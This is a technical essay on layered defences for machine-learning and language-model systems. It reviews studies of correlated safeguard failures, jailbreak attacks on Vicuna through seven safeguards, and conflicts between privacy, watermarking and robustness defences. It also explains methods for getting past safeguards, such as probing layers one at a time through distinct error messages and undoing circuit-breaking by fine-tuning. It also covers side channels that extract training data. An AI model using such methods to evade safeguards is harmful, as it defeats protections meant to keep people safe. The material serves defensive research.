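Knight and Leveson had tested one problem with short programs, and they thought that N-version programming might still be useful, though less reliable than the theory predicted. Some of the method's supporters criticised the study anyway, and the two responded with *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

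Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave the same specification to AI systems that write software in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 set-ups, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 entry tests. Of these, 27 made no mistakes in a million further tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

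Most of the faulty programs went wrong on the same piece of geometry. The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Using different programming languages did not prevent this. Ron and colleagues compared 146 pairs of programs that were written in different languages and had each failed at least once. In 81 pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same tests.

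Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio, when Ron and colleagues tested every possible trio. Much of that gain came from one program that had failed 10,469 times, which its partners could usually outvote. The worst trios still failed 419 times, because at least two of their three programs were wrong on the same tests.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found much the same when they tested 12 models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 88% to 91%. Across their five-program groups, voting achieved 44% of the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently, and less than 30% when all the programs came from one model. The choice of models mattered far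 more than the programming language or the wording of the instructions.

An attack gets past security layers only if every layer misses it, whereas a vote fails when most members are wrong. These experiments also had no attacker choosing inputs to cause failures, so the failures overlapped by accident.

### Hard cases and shared blind spots

Two layers can miss the same attacks even if they have nothing in common, because some attacks are hard for any defence to recognise. Suppose each of the accounting company's classifiers misses 2.5% of ordinary attacks and 40% of difficult ones, and one attack in five is difficult. Each classifier then misses 10% overall. If their misses are independent within each group, the share of attacks that both miss is

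0.8 × 0.025² + 0.2 × 0.4² = 3.25%

This joint failure rate is more than three times the 1% found by multiplying the overall rates, and corresponds to a correlation of 0.25. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) traces the explanation to a model by Eckhardt and Lee, and applies it to AI systems that write, defend and test software.

Layers can also fail together because they share a mechanism. If the company fine-tuned both classifiers from the same open model, the classifiers may share blind spots that another model would not have. Ghanem lists several things that two AI systems can share, including training data, a base model and the tools around them. Buying the second system from another supplier changes only some of these, because suppliers train on much of the same public text.

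If the overlap comes from the shared base model, a classifier built on another family of models should help. If it arises because the attacks are hard to detect, another classifier will probably struggle with them too. The company then needs a different kind of check, such as a rule that blocks any answer containing an account number other than the user's own. Clever wording in the question can get past this rule only if it makes the assistant write the number in a form the rule does not recognise. Yang (2026) found in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* that the misses of two model-based judges of AI agents' actions overlapped far more than those of a model-based judge and a rule-based check.

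Ghanem also suggests testing for a shared origin by comparing how often a checker misses faults produced by a particular system with how often it misses faults planted independently. If the answer classifier misses 30% of the harmful answers that the company's own assistant writes, but only 10% of those from elsewhere, the classifier and the assistant may well share a blind spot. The comparison is fair only if both sets of answers are equally hard to judge. Ghanem presents the idea that AI builders, defenders and testers fail together as a hypothesis, since nobody has yet measured it across all three roles.

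### Seven safeguards around one language model

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) measured how much the failures of different safeguards overlap under attack in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an open model, and tried to make the model comply with 100 harmful requests, using automated attacks that took each safeguard into account. They then repeated the experiment on Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses more readily.

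Their main complaint about earlier work is that researchers confuse three quantities:

- **Shared vulnerability** is the extent to which the same harmful requests can get past two safeguards when the attacker words each request separately for each safeguard.
- **Shared misses** are cases in which two safeguards let through the very same prompt. This is what the correlation formula describes.
- **Success against the whole stack** is how often an attacker gets past all the safeguards when they run together.

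These measures are not interchangeable. Two safeguards can be vulnerable on the same requests and still protect each other, because a wording that gets past one may fail against the other. Alotaibi and Ahmed admit that an earlier version of their work measured shared vulnerability but described it as failure on the same inputs.

The table gives their results for Vicuna with one safeguard at a time. The last column shows refusals of 100 harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones.

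| Safeguard | Success of the main attack | Success of the second attack type | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Filter for improbable text | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Filter for unusual strings | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Probe of the model's middle layers | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Probe of the model's early layers | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| System prompt that encourages refusal | 75% | 7% | 39% |
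| Vote over altered copies of the prompt | 65% | 19% | 20% |
| Separate classifier | 3% | 19% | 26% |

For shared vulnerability, none of the 15 pairs of safeguards that excluded the classifier could be distinguished from two runs of the same attack against an undefended model. The pairs had correlations between 0.49 and 0.65, which on their own would suggest serious shared weaknesses. But when Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the model three times with no safeguards, the successes in one run correlated with those in another at 0.62 on average. Only five pairs exceeded this baseline, by at most 0.026, while the three correlations averaged to get the baseline differed from one another by up to 0.094.

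Some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others. When Alotaibi and Ahmed accounted for this, 71% of the correlation among those pairs disappeared. The safeguards are still far from independent, but the experiment gives no reason to attribute this to any particular pair of mechanisms.

Shared misses can also make useless safeguards look closely related. On 800 prompts that every safeguard saw, the filter for improbable text and the early-layer probe had a correlation of 1, because neither blocked a single prompt. Each also had a correlation of 1 with the undefended model. Four of the seven safeguards passed on the model's own answers almost every time. Anyone measuring overlap should therefore run the undefended model on the same prompts to identify layers that have little or no effect.

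Only the classifier made a large difference to the main attack, reducing its success rate from 74% to 3%. It barely helped against the second attack, which used about a thirtieth as many tries and succeeded 22% of the time with no safeguard and 19% with the classifier. The system prompt was useless against the main attack but was the best of the seven safeguards against the second. A company that tested with only one of these attacks would probably have discarded the safeguard it needed against the other.

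With all seven safeguards running, the main attack succeeded 2% of the time, too close to the 3% against the classifier alone to show any benefit from the other six. So Alotaibi and Ahmed tested those six without the classifier. The expected success rate against the six together was 47%, based on the requests that had got past every one of them in separate tests. The actual rate was 57%.

Both models are small and date from 2023, and the attacks used single messages instead of long conversations, so the exact percentages may not apply to current systems. The method also works least well on safeguards that almost never fail, where defenders would most like to use it, because there are too few failures to show whether they coincide with another safeguard's. On Llama-2, the attack seldom succeeded, and the baseline correlation varied between 0.17 and 0.50 depending on the pair of runs compared.

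Testers of other highly reliable systems have the same difficulty. Butler and Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence when failure rates have to be extremely low. If the accounting company sends 100 test attacks at its two classifiers and none gets past both, the true joint miss rate could still be almost 3%, at 95% confidence. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.01%, the company would need about 30,000 attacks without a joint miss.

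### False refusals add up

Every layer that can block an attack can also block a harmless question, and a question gets an answer only if all the layers let it through. If three layers each refuse 5% of harmless questions independently, together they refuse 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. The total is lower when the layers refuse the same questions, so overlap, though bad for security, reduces the number of harmless questions refused.

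Alotaibi and Ahmed found such an overlap when they tested seven safeguards separately on Vicuna. At least one safeguard refused 60 of the 100 harmless requests. If the refusals had been independent, the total would have been 81. But when all seven ran together, they refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused by itself. The defences changed one another's strength because two of them alter what the model receives or which answer it returns, so the others no longer worked under the conditions of the separate tests.

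On another set of 400 harmless requests, the combined safeguards refused 398. On Llama-2, all seven together stopped all 300 attacks but also left all 500 harmless requests unanswered. Without safeguards, Llama-2 already refused half of one harmless set and 88% of the other. Both sets consist of requests likely to provoke needless refusals, so ordinary customers would be refused less often. The accounting company should still count refusals with all its layers running, because adding up refusals from separate tests of each layer can give far too low a figure.

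### Attackers who search for a way through

The formulas use a fixed miss rate for each layer, as if attacks were drawn at random from an unchanging distribution. An adaptive attacker, who knows the defences, discards failed attempts and keeps searching for an input that passes every layer. Security against this attacker depends on whether such an input exists and how much work it takes to find.

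Suppose two independent layers together let through 1% of an attacker's attempts. Someone who makes 100 different attempts has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of at least one success. A third independent layer that lets through 10% of what reaches it cuts this to 9.5%, but an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance again. Forcing the attacker to make ten times as many attempts is valuable if each one costs money or risks a ban, but much less so if a script can make thousands for free.

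Attackers who learn from their failures need fewer attempts. If the assistant gives a different error message for each layer, an attacker can tell which layer blocked an attempt and may be able to get past the layers one at a time. Three layers that each let through 10% of attempts would then take about 30 attempts to beat instead of 1,000, provided that getting past one layer does not undo progress on another.

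A layer's miss rate can also change completely from one kind of attack to another. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, the filter for improbable text blocked all 100 prompts from an older kind of attack but none of the 100 from the main one. They conclude that a measurement of overlap may not hold if the safeguards, the attacker or the model changes.

As early as 2017, Warren He and colleagues tested three combinations of weak defences against images altered slightly to fool a classifier. Two used parts chosen to work well together, and the third combined separate detectors. An attacker who knew the defences got past all three with alterations that were still small. In later work on language models, defences that withstood a fixed set of attacks have repeatedly failed once researchers designed attacks against them. Some of these defences ran several safeguards in sequence.

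How much of this applies to the accounting company depends on what the attacker can observe. An attacker using the chat window sees the result of each attempt immediately and can try again. If the attacker instead plants text on a forum, they may wait months for the company to collect it and may never learn whether a filter removed it, so fixed miss rates are a better approximation in that case. This lack of feedback protects the company less if it uses a public filter, because the attacker can download the filter and test text against it first.

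### What a correlated layer still adds

None of this makes a second layer pointless. As Alotaibi and Ahmed point out, it reduces risk whenever it stops anything that the first admits:

reduction in risk = p₁ × (1 − chance that the second layer misses an attack that the first has missed)

If two layers each miss 10% of attacks and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the second layer catches 45% of the attacks that get past the first, which lowers the overall miss rate from 10% to 5.5%. The second layer is much less effective than it would be if the two failed independently, but it still helps. An adaptive attacker may find a way around it, though doing so would take extra work.

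Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked four pairs of safeguards on Vicuna, and none did better than its stronger member alone. The six safeguards without the classifier together allowed 57% of attacks, compared with 65% for the best of them alone. But they also refused 82 of the 100 harmless requests, which few companies would accept for so small a gain.

Dung and Mai recommend that researchers often favour techniques that fail in different circumstances over techniques that fail less often but in the same ones. The accounting company could choose its second layer this way. Suppose its question classifier misses 10% of attacks. The company can add either a similar classifier that misses 5%, where the two classifiers' misses have a correlation of 0.6, or a cruder rule that misses 20% but fails independently. With the similar classifier, 4.4% of attacks get past both layers, compared with 2% with the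 rule. Tested separately, though, the similar classifier misses only a quarter as many attacks as the rule. To see the rule's advantage, the company has to test both candidates on attacks that its first classifier missed, of which the similar classifier would catch about 56% and the rule 80%.

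## When one defence weakens another

The joint miss rates for the accounting company's two classifiers hold only if adding one leaves the other as strong as before. Interference is a change in how well one defence works, caused by adding another. Suppose a new defence misses 10% of attacks and raises the first classifier's miss rate from 10% to 30%. Even if the two fail independently, 3% of attacks get past both, compared with 1% without interference.

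To tell interference from correlated failure, the company has to measure each defence alone and then with the other in place. If a defence's result changes, the two interfere. This happened with Alotaibi and Ahmed's safeguards, which refused 23 harmless requests only when running together.

Defences against different attacks can also interfere with each other, and in these cases there is no joint miss rate to calculate. The company may want an assistant that is hard to fool, keeps customers' records private and is recognisable if somebody steals it. Each aim has its own defence, and many of these defences change the same data or weights. A new defence can also give attackers a new route. Some interference is helpful, as when filtering the data strengthens a later defence, but most of the research concerns the harmful kind.

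### How adversarial training exposes the training data

Adversarial training is a common defence against inputs that someone has altered slightly to fool a model. At each step, the training program makes the small change to an example that most misleads the model, then trains the model to give the right answer anyway.

Membership inference is a privacy attack in which someone who already has a record works out whether it was in the training data. Membership alone can be sensitive. If a hospital trained a model on its patients' records, anyone whose record is in the training data was a patient there.

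*Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Shokri and Mittal, 2019) showed that the defence makes this attack easier. The table gives the paper's results for one form of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes.

| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on training pictures | 100% | 99.99% |
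| Correct on new pictures | 95.01% | 87.25% |
| Correct on altered training pictures | 0% | 96.08% |
| Correct on altered new pictures | 0% | 46.61% |
| Correct guesses about membership | 57.43% | 75.67% |

The third and fourth rows explain the last. Adversarial training trains the model to keep its answer steady when a picture is altered slightly, but it uses only the training pictures. The model therefore resists alterations to those far better than alterations to pictures it has never seen. An attacker can alter a picture in the same way and check how confident the model remains in the right answer. If it is still confident, the picture was probably in the training set. This trick is almost useless against a model with ordinary training, because the alterations defeat the model whether or not the picture was in the training set.

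Guessing at random would be right half the time, so Song and colleagues measure an attacker's advantage as

advantage = 2 × (accuracy − 50%)

Defending a model against adversarial examples can make it leak more about its training data. "Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples" (Song et al., 2019) tested six such defences, three of which come with a mathematical guarantee of robustness. All six increased the risk of membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular example was in the training data. On a CIFAR-10 image classifier, adversarial training raised the attacker's advantage from 14.86% to 51.34%, where 0% is random guessing and 100% is being right every time.

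These figures make the attack look more practical than it was. Half of the test pictures came from the training data, and the researchers chose the confidence threshold that gave the best result. If only one candidate in 100 were in the training data, and the attack were right 76% of the time for members and non-members alike, only about 3% of the candidates it identified as members would be members.

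### Watermarks and the defences that erase them

A company that fears theft can build proof of ownership into its model. With a backdoor watermark, the owner adds some unrelated pictures with arbitrary labels to the training data. A suspect model that gives those pictures the same labels is almost certainly a copy. Because the watermark is itself a backdoor, a defence that suppresses backdoors may also remove it.

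One such defence is differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can affect the trained model. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set Q of possible models,

P(training on D gives a model in Q) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in Q) + δ

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. To protect privacy, the training program caps each example's influence on each update and adds random noise. But a model can learn arbitrary labels for a few odd pictures only by memorising them, and the cap and noise prevent this.

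Szyller and Asokan (2022), in *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, tested this conflict and five others. Besides a watermark of 100 pictures, they tried "radioactive data", which marks a tenth of the training pictures with tiny alterations, and a fingerprint, which changes nothing and looks for signs that a suspect model learned from the owner's data. They combined each with differential privacy and with adversarial training. These are the results for CIFAR-10:

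| Proof of ownership | Alone | With differential privacy | With adversarial training | Altered pictures classified correctly (82% without any mark) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark (share of marked pictures recognised) | 97% | 12% | 97% | 65% |
| Radioactive data (score, at least 0.01 needed) | 0.202 | 0.19 | 0.003 | 81% |
| Fingerprint | Works | Works | Works | Not listed |

With ten classes, 12% is close to guessing. The private model was also right on only 38% of ordinary pictures, so it had learned little. The result for handwritten digits is better evidence, because the private model classified 97% of ordinary digits correctly and recognition of the watermark still fell from 97% to 36%.

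Radioactive data survived differential privacy because many marked pictures push the model in the same direction, so no single picture needs much influence. Adversarial training removed the mark because it replaces every training picture with an altered version, and the marks are themselves small alterations. The watermark survived adversarial training, but the model became easier to fool. This surprised Szyller and Asokan, who suspect that the watermark's arbitrary labels leave points close to ordinary pictures where a small change can flip the model's answer.

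Weakening one defence to save the other did not work. Training the watermark separately, without the cap and noise that make training private, worked better. Watermark recognition returned to 97% on the digits and reached 67% on CIFAR-10. However, part of the training was then no longer private, and the paper leaves open whether the privacy guarantee still holds. The same separation did little for adversarial training.

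The fingerprint avoided these conflicts, but it sometimes identified a model as stolen when somebody had trained it independently on similar data.

A single company could decide which of these defences it values most, but in a longer supply chain, nobody may notice that there is a decision to make. Szyller and Asokan imagine a data seller who marks the data, a training platform that adds a watermark, and a customer who asks for adversarial training. The adversarial training erases the seller's mark, and the platform's watermark makes the customer's model easier to fool.

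### Filters that reveal what they protect

Defences can also leak information without changing how the training program works. Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) found in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* that an attacker can often learn more from a model together with the filters that companies put around it than from the model alone.

Removing duplicates from training data normally helps privacy, because models are more likely to memorise examples that appear repeatedly. But it also means that one record can determine whether another is kept. Suppose an attacker plants a copy of somebody's picture, with a wrong label, in data that a company will collect. If the original is in the data, a filter that deletes every copy of a duplicated picture will delete the planted one too. Otherwise the planted copy stays and the model learns the wrong label. The attacker can check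 for that label by querying the model, and so infer whether the original was in the data.

On CIFAR-10, this attack found 98% of the pictures in the training set and wrongly flagged only 0.01% of those outside it. Without deduplication, the best earlier attack found 6.3% at the same false alarm rate, even with eight planted copies. If one in 100 candidate pictures is in the training set, about 99% of the pictures the new attack flags are training pictures, compared with the 3% calculated above for adversarial training.

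When the filter looked only for exact copies, keeping one copy of each duplicate reduced the attack's success to 40.9%. When the filter also removed near-copies, the attacker could raise success back to 90.4% by adding eight carefully chosen near-copies. The attacker has to get material into the training data and know roughly how the filter works, but the filter may be easy to guess because there are only a few popular deduplication tools.

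Deduplication can also cancel the guarantee of differential privacy, which covers a change of one record in the data that reaches the training program. If one customer's picture causes the filter to delete eight planted near-copies, the data with and without that customer differs by eight records. The limit on how much the probability of any training result can change then grows from a factor of e^ε for one record to e^(kε) for k records. With ε = 3 and k = 8, it rises from about 20 to about 26 billion, which provides no protection.

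Debenedetti and colleagues still recommend removing duplicates, since leaving them in does more harm. Differential privacy also needs deduplicated data, because a person whose record appears eight times gets the same weak guarantee.

A defence against poisoning can leak information in a similar way. In federated learning, participants keep their own data and send only updates to a shared model. FoolsGold, a defence for this setting, gives less weight to participants whose updates look too similar, because they may all be the same attacker. An attacker can therefore imitate a particular participant to find out whether that participant is taking part. If the participant is present, FoolsGold suppresses both of their updates, and the model stops improving on the attacker's data. In one experiment, the attacker guessed correctly 85% of the time, compared with 67.5% for a strong attacker who did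 not use the leak. The experiment had only five ordinary participants, so imitation was probably easier to spot than it would be among thousands.

Other leaks come from filters on the finished system. Some companies block answers that repeat training text word for word. An attacker who sees the system block a passage learns that the passage was in the training data. Debenedetti and colleagues used this to work out the cutoff date for the training data of GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant with millions of users. They also extracted private cryptographic keys from a public language model's training set, and their method works even for keys the model has not memorised.

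The accounting company would run this risk if it blocked any answer that matched a support ticket. The earlier rule, which blocks every account number except the user's own, avoids it because the rule does not depend on what the tickets contain.

Filters that screen questions can reveal what other users have asked. Some filters compare questions across all accounts to catch an attacker who spreads an attack over several of them. An attacker can then send a question similar to one that another user may have asked, and a reaction from the filter suggests that someone did ask it. The company could prevent this by keeping each user's history separate, as McGraw and colleagues' proposal would allow, but the filter would then miss attackers who use several accounts.

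### Predicting which defences conflict

Szyller and Asokan trained over 1,000 models to examine six pairs of defences, so a way to predict conflicts would save a lot of work. A 2024 survey by Duddu, Szyller and Asokan catalogued how defences against one risk unintentionally raise or lower other risks. A company could use the catalogue to reject any pair in which one defence raises a risk that the other is meant to lower. But *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024) notes that this would also reject pairs that work, and that many of the interactions have not been studied.

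Another simple rule is to use defences at different stages, with at most one before training, one during it and one afterwards. Duddu and colleagues replaced this with a rule based on why defences conflict:

1. If both defences act at the same stage, look at what the later one changes. If it changes the whole model or every training record, expect a conflict, because it may overwrite the earlier defence. Otherwise expect none.
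2. If they act at different stages, ask whether the earlier one relies on a weakness, as a watermark relies on a backdoor. If it doesn't, expect no conflict.
3. If it does, ask whether the later defence protects against that weakness, deliberately or as a side effect. If so, expect a conflict.

They scored both rules by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of compatible pairs and the share of conflicting pairs that a rule identifies correctly. On eight pairs from earlier studies, their rule scored 90% and the different-stages rule 40%. They then tested 30 new pairs on pictures of clothing and faces. Their rule correctly identified all 22 compatible pairs and five of the eight conflicting pairs, for a score of 81%. When they adjusted the settings, one of the three missed pairs no longer conflicted, which raised the score to 86%.

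The different-stages rule scored 36% on the new pairs, worse than the 50% from calling every pair compatible. All eight conflicts were between defences at different stages, and all six pairs at the same stage worked. A later defence acts on the data or model that earlier defences have prepared, and can undo their effects. Two defences that both act after training may not affect each other. However, Duddu and colleagues left out ten pairs in which both defences act during training. Both rules predict conflicts in those pairs, so the experiment excluded the cases most likely to favour the simpler rule.

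The errors that Duddu and colleagues' rule made on the new pairs were dangerous, because it passed defences that conflict. The worst case was adversarial training followed by pruning, which removes parts of a model that seem to hold a backdoor. Pruning cut accuracy on altered pictures of clothing from 77% to 46%, and on altered pictures of faces from 37% to zero. The rule predicted no conflict because adversarial training doesn't rely on a weakness. The researchers suspect that pruning removes weights the model also needs to resist altered inputs.

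The rule can also predict a conflict correctly but explain it wrongly. It predicts that watermarking and adversarial training will conflict because adversarial training suppresses the watermark. In Szyller and Asokan's measurements, the watermark stayed intact, but the model became less resistant to altered inputs. A company that relied on the rule's explanation would check the watermark, find it working and conclude that the two defences were compatible.

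For combinations of more than two defences, Duddu and colleagues apply the rule to each pair and expect the combination to fail only if some pair conflicts. They tested five sets of three defences to show that three can work together, but did not look for sets that fail even though every pair in them is compatible.

### Landseer's 700 combinations

*Landseer* (Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues, 2026) presents software that automatically tests larger sets of defences. The software packages each defence as a separate module, runs the modules in different combinations and orders, and measures the model's accuracy and the strength of each defence.

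Finding defences that would run was a large part of the work. Of the 35 defences Sharma and colleagues surveyed, 11 had no public code, another four were designed for tables of data instead of images, and six had bugs that nobody could fix. They integrated 11 of the remaining 14. A company that chose defences from the research literature would probably lose many of its candidates for the same reasons.

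Sharma and colleagues tested more than 700 combinations of the 11 defences on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-20, a small image classifier. They ignored changes of less than 2%, called changes between 2% and 5% moderate, and called larger changes severe. They report these bands instead of exact sizes, so their results do not show which conflict was the largest.

Sharma and colleagues compared 15 pairs of defences with earlier work and found conflicts in eight. Earlier researchers had reported or predicted no conflict in three of these eight. These were adversarial training with fingerprinting, adversarial training with a method for explaining the model's answers, and differential privacy with fingerprinting. The results only weakly refute the earlier claims, because some of those claims were predictions without an experiment and others came from different techniques or models. Sharma and colleagues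 also point out that Szyller and Asokan reported whether the fingerprint still worked but not whether the other defence did.

Adversarial training and watermarking each conflicted with removing backdoors from the finished model, but not with removing outliers (examples that look unlike the rest) from the data before training. The experiment cannot show whether this difference comes from the stage of the clean-up or the technique used, because outlier removal deletes training examples, while backdoor removal prunes parts of the network.

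The order of the defences also mattered, sometimes only when more than two were combined. With only watermarking and outlier removal, the order made no difference. Once Sharma and colleagues added adversarial training, the watermark was much weaker if outlier removal came second. One plausible explanation is that the filter deletes some of the watermarked pictures as outliers, leaving a mark too faint to survive further training. A company that tested only watermarking and outlier removal would have concluded that it could run them in either order.

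In more than 95% of combinations, defences that act before or during training interfered with others. However, Landseer also counts improvements as interference, and some of the changes may be noise. When checking whether they could reproduce published results, Sharma and colleagues accepted differences of up to 3% as normal variation between runs, and a 2% change is within that range. In one set of five defences, adding either a fingerprint or an explanation method apparently made the model much more resistant to altered inputs. Neither method changes the model, so variation between runs or a quirk of the set-up seems a likelier explanation than a real benefit.

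Landseer's results for differential privacy come from a very weak setting, with ε at 50, whereas Szyller and Asokan used an ε of 3. A lower ε needs more noise, so conflicts with watermarks and other defences could be worse than Landseer's results suggest.

### From image classifiers to language models

Apart from the attacks on filters, nearly all of these measurements come from small image classifiers, so the percentages should not be applied to the accounting company's assistant. Duddu and colleagues found that even a change of data can make a defence unusable. When they tried a table of census records, only four of their 11 defences still applied. Those four gave two pairs worth testing, and both were compatible, as the rule had predicted. The researchers left language models for later work.

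The reasons two defences conflict may generalise better than the size of the conflict. Differential privacy limits what a model can memorise from a few records, and a backdoor watermark depends on such memorisation, whether the records are pictures or sentences. Szyller and Asokan doubt that a larger model would reduce the conflict, even though it has more capacity for both defences, because their models had already learned their tasks well by the usual measures and larger models use up the privacy allowance faster. They did not test this argument on large models.

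Adversarial training is a less clear case. Song and colleagues' explanation depends on a large gap between how well a model resists altered training pictures and how well it resists altered new ones. A language model that sees each passage only once or twice may have a smaller gap. A model fine-tuned repeatedly on a company's few thousand support tickets is closer to those in the original experiment.

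Side channels transfer best to other kinds of model, because they depend on what the filter does and hardly at all on the model. Debenedetti and colleagues attacked a working programming assistant as well as image classifiers, and they describe a version of the deduplication attack for text. It could reveal one unknown word, such as the name of a medical condition, in a form whose other wording the attacker knows. The accounting company removes duplicates from a mixture of forum threads and support tickets, and many tickets follow a template. An outsider who knew the template could post near-copies of tickets on the forum. If the company removed duplicates from the two sources separately, forum posts could not affect which tickets the filter deletes, and tickets could not affect which posts it deletes. Text that appears in both sources would then be kept twice, which matters little if the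 overlap is small.

The company has to repeat its measurements each time it adds a defence that changes the weights. If it fine-tunes with differential privacy to protect the tickets and adds a watermark to recognise stolen copies, it should test the watermark on the quantised and compiled model it will serve. It should also repeat its privacy tests, because the training that strengthens the watermark may have run without the cap and noise that differential privacy requires.

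## Combinations of defences that have been shown to help

Some pairs of defences protect better than either defence does alone. For language models, the clearest measured example concerns open models, whose developers have to assume that somebody will try to undo every safeguard.

### Filtered training data and circuit-breaking

Anyone who downloads an open model can train it further, and a few hundred steps are usually enough to remove the restraints its developer added at the end of training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether safety lasts longer if the model never learns the dangerous material, in this case biology that might help somebody make a weapon. They measured dangerous ability indirectly, using a public set of multiple-choice questions about related but harmless facts.

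O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. Their filter kept any document containing fewer than two words from a blocklist. In some versions, a small classifier then checked the remaining documents and kept those it judged harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the blocklist flagged, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in the final phase. This must have removed many harmless biology documents too, but the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

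The filtered models were then trained on relevant scientific text to try to teach them the missing material. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training on 300 million tokens, over ten times more than models whose safeguards were added after training.

The main safeguard they compared with filtering was circuit-breaking, a form of extra training that disrupts a finished model's internal states when it processes harmful text. These states are long lists of numbers that each layer of the model passes to the next. The training keeps the numbers as they were on harmless text, but on harmful text it pushes them at right angles to their original direction, to scramble the information that later layers would have used. This worked about as well as filtering while nobody changed the weights. But further training quickly undid it, even training on ordinary Wikipedia articles, which left the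 filtered models as ignorant as before.

A different weakness of filtering is that it doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and tested models on them with and without the abstract in the prompt. Models trained on filtered data did well when given the abstract, while models with circuit-breaking did badly even with the abstract, which contained the answer.

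| Attack | Filtering | Circuit-breaking | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training on the dangerous subject | Resists | Fails | Resists |
| Supplying the information in the prompt | Fails | Resists | Resists |
| Further training, then supplying the information | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The two defences complement each other because filtering keeps knowledge out of the weights, while circuit-breaking impairs the model's handling of a subject wherever the information comes from. In the first two rows, each defence stops the attack that the other misses. The models with both defences also held up better against prompts containing 16 worked examples and against direct manipulation of their internal states. O'Brien and colleagues found no sign that circuit-breaking weakened filtering, whereas in many of the pairs that Landseer tested, one defence weakened the other.

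The third row shows a serious gap. Further training probably removes the circuit-breaking, and the passage in the prompt then supplies the missing knowledge. The attacker needs only a training run and a suitable document, so the effort of beating the two defences adds up instead of multiplying. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the document could read it themselves, so the model may not help them much.

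A company that keeps its weights private is better placed because its customers can put text in the prompt but can't retrain the model. Only the second row matters for that company, unless somebody steals the weights.

O'Brien and colleagues also tested a defence that taught models falsehoods. They had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite biology texts to include errors, then mixed these texts into the final phase of training. This was not clearly better than filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous subject. The researchers suspect that the false texts made the models familiar enough with biology to exploit quirks in the questions.

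They also concede that 10,000 steps is not many, because anyone who can run 100 steps can run a few thousand more for little extra money. Good training text may be harder to get, since the documents and questions behind the benchmark cost more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material would probably need rarer expertise.

Filtering may not work for every kind of harm. Other researchers removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering is much better suited to precise facts that appear in few documents than to general tendencies such as rudeness or obedience.

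The accounting company's customer records are facts of the first kind. If the company removes tax details from support tickets before training, as McGraw and colleagues proposed, the model's weights will not contain those details and no attack can extract them from there. But the assistant can also look up customer accounts, which puts the same details in its prompt, so the company still needs a defence at that point, such as the rule that blocks other people's account numbers.

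### Guarantees that cover training and serving together

Tests show only that particular attacks failed, whereas a certificate is a mathematical proof that no attack of a stated kind could have changed a particular answer. Most certificates cover one stage. A certificate against altered inputs treats the weights as fixed, and a certificate against poisoned training data treats the input as fixed. A backdoor attack changes both, so a company could have both certificates and still be vulnerable. A joint certificate covers both changes together, and nobody has to estimate how far the failures of two layers overlap.

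Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2024), in *FullCert*, produced the first joint certificate that holds with certainty instead of high probability. For an input x with the correct answer y, it establishes that

f_θ(x′) = y for every θ in Θ and every x′ within ε′ of x

Here Θ contains every set of weights that training could have produced if the attacker had changed each number in the training inputs by at most ε. The input x′ is any version of x in which the attacker has changed each number by at most ε′. The certificate holds if every model with weights in Θ gives the right answer for every such x′.

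Nobody can train infinitely many models, so the method trains one model and keeps a range for each weight instead of a single value. Suppose a weight lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and the next training step subtracts something between 0.1 and 0.3. The new range is 0.6 to 1.0, which is twice as wide. Subtracting ranges this way never makes them narrower, so after many steps they include weights that no attack could have produced. The certificate remains valid, but the method fails to certify many safe answers.

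Lorenz and colleagues measured certified accuracy, the share of test inputs for which they could guarantee the right answer. They reached 75% on a toy problem of sorting points on a plane into two classes, and 60% on telling handwritten ones from sevens, where guessing would be right about half the time. These figures assume an attacker who can change each value in the data by at most 0.001 in the first case and 0.0001 in the second. The guarantee also doesn't cover an attacker who adds new examples, as someone posting on a forum would.

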